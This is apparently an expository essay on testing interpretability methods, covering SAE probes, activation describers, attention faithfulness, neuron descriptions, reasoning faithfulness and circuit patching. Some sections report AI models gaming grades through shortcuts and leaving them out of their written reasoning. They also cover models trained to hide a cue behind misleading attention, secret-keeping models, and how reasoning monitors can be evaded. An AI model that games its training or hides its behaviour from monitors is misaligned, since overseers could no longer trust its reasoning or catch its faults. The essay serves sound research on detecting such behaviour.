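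For an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The competitors worked on the raw activations. They were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. What they wanted to know was how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available:

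gain = AUC(winner among baselines and SAE probes) − AUC(winner among baselines alone)

Validation data decide both winners, and test data supply both AUCs. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average gain was slightly negative. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried harder conditions:

- as few as 2 training examples
- classes making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data
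- up to half of the training labels flipped
- test examples of a different kind from the training examples, on eight tasks

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. For the last two, validation data would predict test performance poorly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. An SAE probe can fail on new kinds of text. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

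### Early gains that disappeared

In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" and had wanted SAEs to win. They describe three cases.

The first was an apparent advantage on very noisy datasets. It came from taking the highest test score, and it disappeared when they chose the winner using validation data.

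The second involved information spread over a whole text. An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. The Anthropic study had given its baseline the whole text by taking the maximum of each activation dimension, which works poorly because a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote a better baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token:

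score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, q determines the weights, and v reads off the property. Adding this baseline to the comparison lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets (the paper mentions 60), so the win counts are probably small.

The third case was finding faults in datasets. One SAE feature seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences, and it conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did considerably better than logistic regression. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. In another dataset,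 a feature for punctuation revealed that AI-written text tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. The researchers later found both problems using logistic regression as well.

A commenter on the post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose a comparison like this. All the probes read layer 20, the best layer for the baselines. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, a few SAE features will not capture it, but an ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. The SAEs also had a small advantage, because Kantamneni and colleagues had used average test scores to decide which SAEs to include. The study is strong evidence against using SAEs for probing, but weaker evidence that their features aren't real, since Kantamneni and colleagues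 acknowledge that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

### Detecting and steering concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a wider range of methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so the SAEs were on home ground. For steering, another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean

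3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and 0 if any rating is 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
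| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

An SAE paper that reported only the 0.695 could truthfully claim that its features detect concepts well above chance. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closes about 90% of the gap to the best method, so most of the failure comes from inaccurate descriptions. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But counting words, which requires no neural network, does almost as well as the improved SAE, so a detection score of 0.91 on these texts is weak evidence that any method has found something inside the model.

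A new method has to be compared with a simpler one that is good at the same task. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a paper would have shown very little if its steering method beat only a probe.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs had not been tested fairly. They matched features to topics using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAE features then steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think that prompting can seem an unfair comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That could matter in a study of how models represent concepts, but not when the claim is about usefulness, because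 anyone who wants to steer a chat model can prompt it.

Jørgensen and Hansen weaken their comparison by reusing the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues reported for different concepts, instead of running LoRA themselves. Prompting did better on the new, simpler topics than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. They also state that *AxBench* used a single steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's result does show that some SAE features steer well once someone has picked them with labelled data.

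### Recognising harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results on a safety task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on requests from other sources, disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless test prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something like synonyms for its key words. The team expected SAE probes to do better on this unfamiliar data, because a probe on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

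Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better than probes on SAE features, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts, but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

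A further experiment, in which the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, helps explain why. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered little for familiar prompts but more for new ones. Smith and colleagues were still unsure what this means for SAEs in general, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. These findings, together with other negative results, persuaded them to give SAE research a lower priority.

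They did find SAEs helpful for cleaning the data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes in an early version of the dataset, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing such problems probably improved the linear probe as well, so the final comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

### Describing activations without seeing them

Some methods use a language model to describe another model's activations. The describing model might work out the answer from the text that the other model was reading. A no-access baseline tests for this by answering the same questions from the text, without access to the activations.

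*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known methods with this baseline. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that is reading a question about it, and needs no training. LIT trains the describer on questions and answers about activations. In the standard tests, the target model (the one under study) reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the method is then used to answer a question such as what the country's currency is. On six such tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, LIT averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model, given only the text and the question, also averaged 0.64. With another model, Ministral, this baseline scored 0.68, higher than both methods. LIT did significantly better than the baseline on two of the Llama tasks, both about athletes.

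Li and colleagues tested whether a describer could recover the text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input and passed the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which answered the same questions. This method also averages 0.64. A system that worked by reconstructing the text would therefore score as well as LIT, though this does not prove that LIT works that way.

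### Separating the target's knowledge from the describer's

A better test uses facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on biographies of them and interviews with them. In the first version, the attributes matched what the names would suggest. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin.

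| Version | Question only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the facts reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.03. When Li and colleagues gave the describers activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, the answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so the describers were apparently guessing from the names.

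The researchers also reversed the test by training the describer on made-up facts that the target had never been trained on. A faithful describer should have failed, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes. Chance could explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, LIT's average of 0.27 was no lower than the 0.24 it reached when the target had been trained on the facts too.

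The zeros in the table's last row are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the made-up facts, but a fact can be in a model's weights without being easy to read from the activations a describer receives. In a related experiment with 200 made-up people, a linear probe on the target's activations was only 18% to 38% accurate. A describer cannot report information missing from its input, so this kind of test also needs evidence that the facts could be read from the activations.

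The same problem arises in tests of whether models can introspect. In some experiments, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Earlier papers took success as evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined these experiments and found that simple classifiers could do as well using only the input embeddings.

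In one case, the label recorded whether a model relied on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted two versions of this three-way label with accuracies of 0.48 and 0.42. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of the two names, here "France" and "Rome", reached 0.57 and 0.50. The classifier's training data was drawn from 450 examples, while Gemma had 30, which would make this an unfair comparison of learning methods. But it still shows that the label can largely be predicted from the input alone, which is what the comparison was meant to test.

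### Newer methods with a no-access baseline

Developers of these methods have begun to design their tests with this problem in mind. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on a wider mix of tasks, then asked them about secrets that other researchers had trained into models. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations.

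The prompts do not contain the secret word, so a baseline that only reads the text would be too weak here. Someone without access to the activations could still question the model, for example by making it continue a sentence that begins "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracle with such methods on three secret-keeping tasks. The oracle matched or beat the best of them on two tasks, and questioning the model worked better on the third. These results are still better evidence that the oracle has access to the target's knowledge than anything on the currency task.

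In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) treat reconstruction of the text as a known flaw in evaluations. To make their training data, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They also tested how well an existing oracle could explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Their baseline was the same 8-billion-parameter model reading the full text without access to the activations. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50, and the second score was higher than the baseline's.

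Bauer and colleagues recommend varying the number of activations before making such comparisons. Tuning both methods equally would require varying the baseline's prompt too, and a safety team could give the text to a much stronger model. Bauer and colleagues also acknowledge that extra training on narrow tasks did not make their oracles outperform linear probes, and that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's reasoning.

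### Finding what nobody was looking for

In most of the SAE comparisons, the researchers named the concept in advance, which defenders of SAEs consider decisive. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most valuable when the goal is to find the concept. For example, a newspaper might want to know what makes people click on headlines. Someone who already suspects that surprise matters can train a probe for it, but an SAE can supply thousands of candidate concepts, including ones that nobody thought to test.

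This is a reasonable explanation of why SAEs do worse at probing and steering, but discovery has simpler methods too, and SAEs should be compared with them. The newspaper could show a language model a few hundred popular and unpopular headlines and ask it how the two groups differ. A fair test would give both methods the same headlines and budget, then count how many of each method's suggestions predict clicks on held-out headlines. The test should include rare concepts, because the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data mostly recovered common ones.

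The dataset faults show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Logistic regression also found the punctuation problem, but only after the researchers had noticed it through an SAE feature. They accept that the SAE made the faults much easier to notice, and that their logistic regression check might miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest pattern. To measure that advantage, one group would need to search with the SAE and another without it, on datasets whose faults neither group knows.

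*AuditBench* (2026) has a suitable design for safety work. An AI agent uses a default set of tools to investigate a model with hidden behaviours. In some versions, the agent also receives an activation oracle's descriptions of that model on 50 prompts, or the output of the logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into predicted words. The evidence for a tool is the difference between the agent's success rates with and without it.

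Such trials need to be fairly large. Suppose agents with a new tool uncover 14 of 20 hidden behaviours, and agents without it uncover 9 of another 20. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 15 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to 55 points, so even a gain this large could be due to chance.

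## Telling a faithful explanation from a convincing one

Many papers support an explanation by showing that people agree with it. For example, doctors approve of a heatmap, or raters prefer one set of written descriptions to another, and the paper reports this as evidence about the model. But raters who have not seen what the model computes can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

### A heatmap that doctors approve of

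Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of the pneumonia cases in the training data come from one ward, where the scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The network learns to rely on the mark. The hospital's explanation method favours detailed areas, so its heatmaps highlight the lungs. Doctors look at 100 heatmaps and judge that 92 highlight the right area.

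The team then alters some images. The network gives one X-ray a 0.94 probability of pneumonia. Blurring the highlighted part of the lung lowers this to 0.93, while erasing the mark lowers it to 0.11. Pasting the mark onto a healthy patient's X-ray raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90. The heatmap was a false explanation of the network's prediction. The doctors were right that pneumonia appears in the lungs, but they compared the heatmap only with their knowledge of the disease, so they would have given it the same rating whatever the network relied on.

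A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the corner, and the doctors would probably have rejected it. A team that used the doctors' approval to choose between two explanation methods would therefore have chosen the wrong one. Disapproval can still be useful, because a highlighted corner should make someone ask whether the method or the network is at fault.

Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, yet none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer. Such a system would be dangerous if a judge took the highlights as the model's reasons for predicting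 that a defendant will reoffend.

### The attention debate

Attention weights are a good test case because they are part of the model's own calculation, which makes them look faithful by design. In 2019 two papers disagreed about whether they explain predictions. Both mainly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers, h_t, for each word. The model averages these lists using attention weights α_t, which add up to 1, and calculates its output from the average:

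ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

Here θ is a set of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested this in three ways:

- They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word.
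- They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output.
- They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output probability by no more than 0.01.

The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Shuffling the attention weights often made little difference to the model's output, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output.

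This can happen because the output depends on the weighted average of one score per word, s_t = θ · h_t. A BiLSTM can spread information through the whole text, so that the h_t for "was" also reflects the sentiment of the sentence around it. If every word in a review has a score of about −4.6, any set of weights gives σ(−4.6), or about 0.01. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information was the cause, and results from a simpler model support them. When each h_t depended only on its own word, the correlation between the weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification datasets. However, changing the weights did change a BiLSTM's output on hospital records that it classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are decisive.

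Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiments with alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that calculates them and chosen new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

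Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word an equal weight. On two news datasets this hardly affected performance, so they dropped those datasets. They also retrained the models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, this alone produced very different attention weights, so the differences that Jain and Wallace found there were less surprising.

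They then trained a complete adversarial model to give the same predictions as the original with different attention, using the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Finally, they gave each model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes every word separately, to see whether the weights helped it classify the texts. The table shows results for λ = 0.001. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and the distance between the two sets of attention weights can be at most 0.69.

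| Dataset | Original model (F1) | Adversarial model (F1) | Distance between weights | Simple network with original weights (F1) | Simple network with adversarial weights (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

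Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise the last two columns. On three of the four datasets, the adversarial weights were much worse guides, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. But this test shows whether the weights pick out words that help another network predict the label, not whether the original model relied on those words. If the original model relied on odd cues, a faithful explanation of it might be a poor guide for any other network.

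The IMDb results also support Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. A single adversarial model, trained without choosing weights for individual reviews, performed as well as the original, though its attention was almost as far from the original's as possible. This doesn't prove that the original attention was unfaithful, because the adversary is a different model and may reach its answers differently. Both sets of weights could therefore be accurate.

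The two papers did settle that, in models like these, a large attention weight is not enough to show that a word was responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should make anyone looking for one true explanation in attention more cautious, but they consider the criticism irrelevant to researchers who want only a plausible explanation. The papers left open how faithful attention is in particular models and tasks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work that found the answer depends heavily on the task. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist to measure importance.

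### Attention that hides a cue

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights could not have misled an auditor, because the model never produced them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose real attention weights were misleading. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the models to rely on gender. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

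R = −λ log(1 − A)

where A is the share of attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.". The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows as their share rises. In a BiLSTM, the share fell from 50.3% to less than 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was evidently still relying on gender.

A related task, in which pronouns alone determined the label, helps explain how. After training, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero, and the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly because it had passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention step. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a model that could not pass information between words.

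Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each of three occupation models and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They gave ordinary attention 3.00 out of 4 for how well the highlights captured the model's reasons, and the manipulated version 2.67. A model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because it put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word. The students could recognise a crude false explanation but not one that still highlighted words like "medicine".

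This study shows that people's confidence in an explanation can stay almost the same after researchers remove the one fact an auditor would need. The study is small and tests deliberate deception, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect. The 66% doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knew which individual predictions depended on gender.

### Written descriptions of neurons

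A written explanation is even easier to believe than a heatmap. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. In its own summary, OpenAI says the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, the level at which a description supposedly covers most of what strongly activates the neuron. Most of those neurons were not very interesting.

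Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a random 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. (They counted about 1,700 of these in the released data.) For each description, they collected sentences containing words that fit it, and other sentences containing words on which the neuron was active. They then measured

- precision: the share of the words fitting the description on which the neuron was active
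- recall: the share of the words activating the neuron that fit the description

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since the real pairs had a combined score of 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons.

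High simulation scores can coexist with these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. Each score used ten, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if a test passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five random ones will is

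1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the description will usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Huang and colleagues found the errors by looking for them, with sentences written to contain each word that the description covers.

Their recall figure may somewhat understate how good the explanations are, because they counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's interpretation of a high score concerned only the strongest activations. But the same rule makes high precision easier to achieve, so the precision of 0.64 is, if anything, an overstatement.

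Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. To test a group of neurons described as responding to years, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set those neurons to the values they have when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They chose neurons by their description scores, at random, or by how selectively the neurons responded to the relevant words.

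Choosing neurons by description score worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing by the activations themselves worked far better on every task, which shows that more influential groups of neurons existed and that choosing by description score missed them. Without this comparison, the failure could have meant only that the concepts are spread over many neurons, since no single neuron had a clear effect. The activation method did have an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs. OpenAI had acknowledged that its descriptions cover what activates a neuron and not its later effects, so this result counts mainly against using them to decide which neurons to edit.

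Vague wording makes errors in these descriptions hard to notice. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron is active on "pasta", a reader may count that as a success, and if it isn't, the reader may decide that the description never included pasta. The research group EleutherAI reports that language models' explanations of features resemble those that people write. That is a reason to let a model write them, but the resemblance doesn't show that the explanations are correct, because a person and a model who look at the same few strong examples can miss the same exceptions.

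### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". The models shifted towards answering "(A)", and biases like this lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

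Those models are now old, and neither was trained specifically to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that were. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

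Training directly on a model's written reasoning can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by the LessWrong user Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates the effect from an existing run in which such training had happened. Google looked at shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good grade without properly doing the task. During training, the wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

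The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, though it is sometimes described as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start (89 mentioned, 11 not) became 126 at the end (about 80 mentioned, 46 not). By that estimate, openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. A safety team that tracked only the wording would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

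This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

### Informative but incomplete reasoning

The evaluation group METR made a good case in 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, that reasoning text can be valuable even when it leaves things out. The model reads its own reasoning as it produces the answer, so the text can affect the result, unlike a justification written afterwards. In a long calculation, later steps may depend on numbers that exist only in the text. A hint like the professor's remark needs no such steps, so a model can follow it without writing anything about it. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them, the reasoning nearly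 always showed that the models had used the hints.

Monitoring doesn't require the text to be complete, only to reveal bad behaviour often enough to catch it. At the start of Google's run, a monitor that read the reasoning could in principle have noticed 88.8% of the shortcuts. If a model takes three shortcuts and each has an independent 11.2% chance of going unmentioned, the chance that all three go unmentioned is about 0.1%. If each has a 36.4% chance, it is nearly 5%. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a model may consistently omit one kind of shortcut, and that kind could be the most serious.

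So an incriminating passage in a model's reasoning is useful evidence, but the absence of one proves much less, and how much less depends on the model and its training. CoTControl is a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on it than all current models, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

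### Tests that separate the two

An explanation can earn trust by predicting what the model will do on inputs that its authors have not examined. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, consider such predictions the main way to judge whether a scientific theory is accurate. For explanations, one version gives people the input and the explanation, but not the output, and asks them to predict the model's answer. Their accuracy needs a baseline, because people may guess the answer from the input alone:

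gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The choice of inputs matters as much as the baseline. Suppose the pneumonia network relies entirely on the scanner mark, and the mark correctly indicates whether the patient has pneumonia in 180 of 200 test X-rays. Doctors who believe the lung explanation and read the X-rays perfectly will predict the network's answer on those 180 and score 90%. They will be wrong on the other 20, which show healthy lungs with the mark or diseased lungs without it. The two explanations lead to different predictions only on those 20 images, so the test should include many more like them.

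Changing what the explanation names is a more direct test. If the heatmap highlights the lung, altering the lung should change the output, and altering the corner by a similar amount should not. The second check is easy to forget, but without it a team could see the output change and never discover that the network also relies on the mark in the corner. An unchanged output is inconclusive when the input contains several cues that are each enough for the prediction. Researchers can test written reasoning the same way. If a model attributes its answer to a figure in a report, they can change the figure, and they can also remove a suspicious hint that the reasoning never mentions.

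These tests still require someone to think of the right change. Planting a false cue avoids this, because the researchers know what the explanation should reveal:

1. Add a cue to the training data that predicts the label, such as a mark on most of the pneumonia X-rays.
2. Train the network, then add and remove the cue on new images to confirm that the network relies on it.
3. Give the explanations to people who do not know about the cue, and ask what the network relies on.
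4. Repeat with a network trained on images where the mark is equally common in both classes, to see whether the method reports the mark when the network does not rely on it.

Pruthi and colleagues' datasets work on the same principle. In one, they attached an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review. Models given only the Wikipedia sentence were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, while BERT reached 90.8% when it also had the review. An explanation that credited BERT's success to the Wikipedia sentence would be wrong, however sensible it looked. When the researchers penalised attention to the review, BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%, but almost none of the attention they measured was on the review. An explanation based on that attention would therefore have missed the text BERT relied on.

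## Testing claims about cause and mechanism

Changing a model's input shows what the model responds to. A claim about mechanism concerns the steps between input and output, so researchers test it by changing activations inside the model. The language-model circuit they have studied most performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

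### Patching and ablation step by step

A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The usual measure on this task, F, is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over many such sentences. Patching one attention head takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference, say 4.0.
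2. Run it on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and save the activations. The right answer is now "John", so the difference is about −4.0.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the results. If the difference falls from 4.0 to 1.0, the head carries information about who gave the drink. If it stays at 4.0, either the head carries no such information or another component makes up for the change.

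Ablation works the same way, except that the replacement, such as zero or an average, should carry no information about the answer. To test a whole circuit, researchers replace everything outside it and calculate

score = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(whole model) − F(nothing))

where F(nothing) is the logit difference when they replace every component. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. The table gives an invented example for a single circuit.

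| Replacement for activations outside the circuit | F(whole model) | F(nothing) | F(circuit) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over sentences with unrelated names | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| Activations from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the rest of the model has no information about which name to choose, and the circuit does the task almost alone. In the second, the rest of the model pushes the output towards "John", which cancels the circuit's push towards "Mary". Both scores are correct, but readers of a paper that reported only the 0.90 couldn't tell how the circuit does under the harder test.

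Scores can also exceed 1, because ablation may remove components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit score of 3.48 for one kind of sentence in a small model, and 0.07 for another kind in a different model. The 3.48 is a poor result, because a circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, not exaggerate it.

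### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit behind this task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect it directly and then the heads that feed those. They ended up with 26 heads, most of which contribute to a three-step procedure:

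1. Some heads detect that a name, here "John", has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this signal to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" separately tested the roles it assigned to attention heads. For example, it calculated what a name mover head would write if that head attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

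They then judged the whole circuit by three criteria. The first, faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit alone matches the model's performance. When they replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. The 87% is a plain ratio, without F(nothing) subtracted. Subtracting it should make little difference here, because a model with no information about the names would favour each equally often, making F(nothing) roughly zero.

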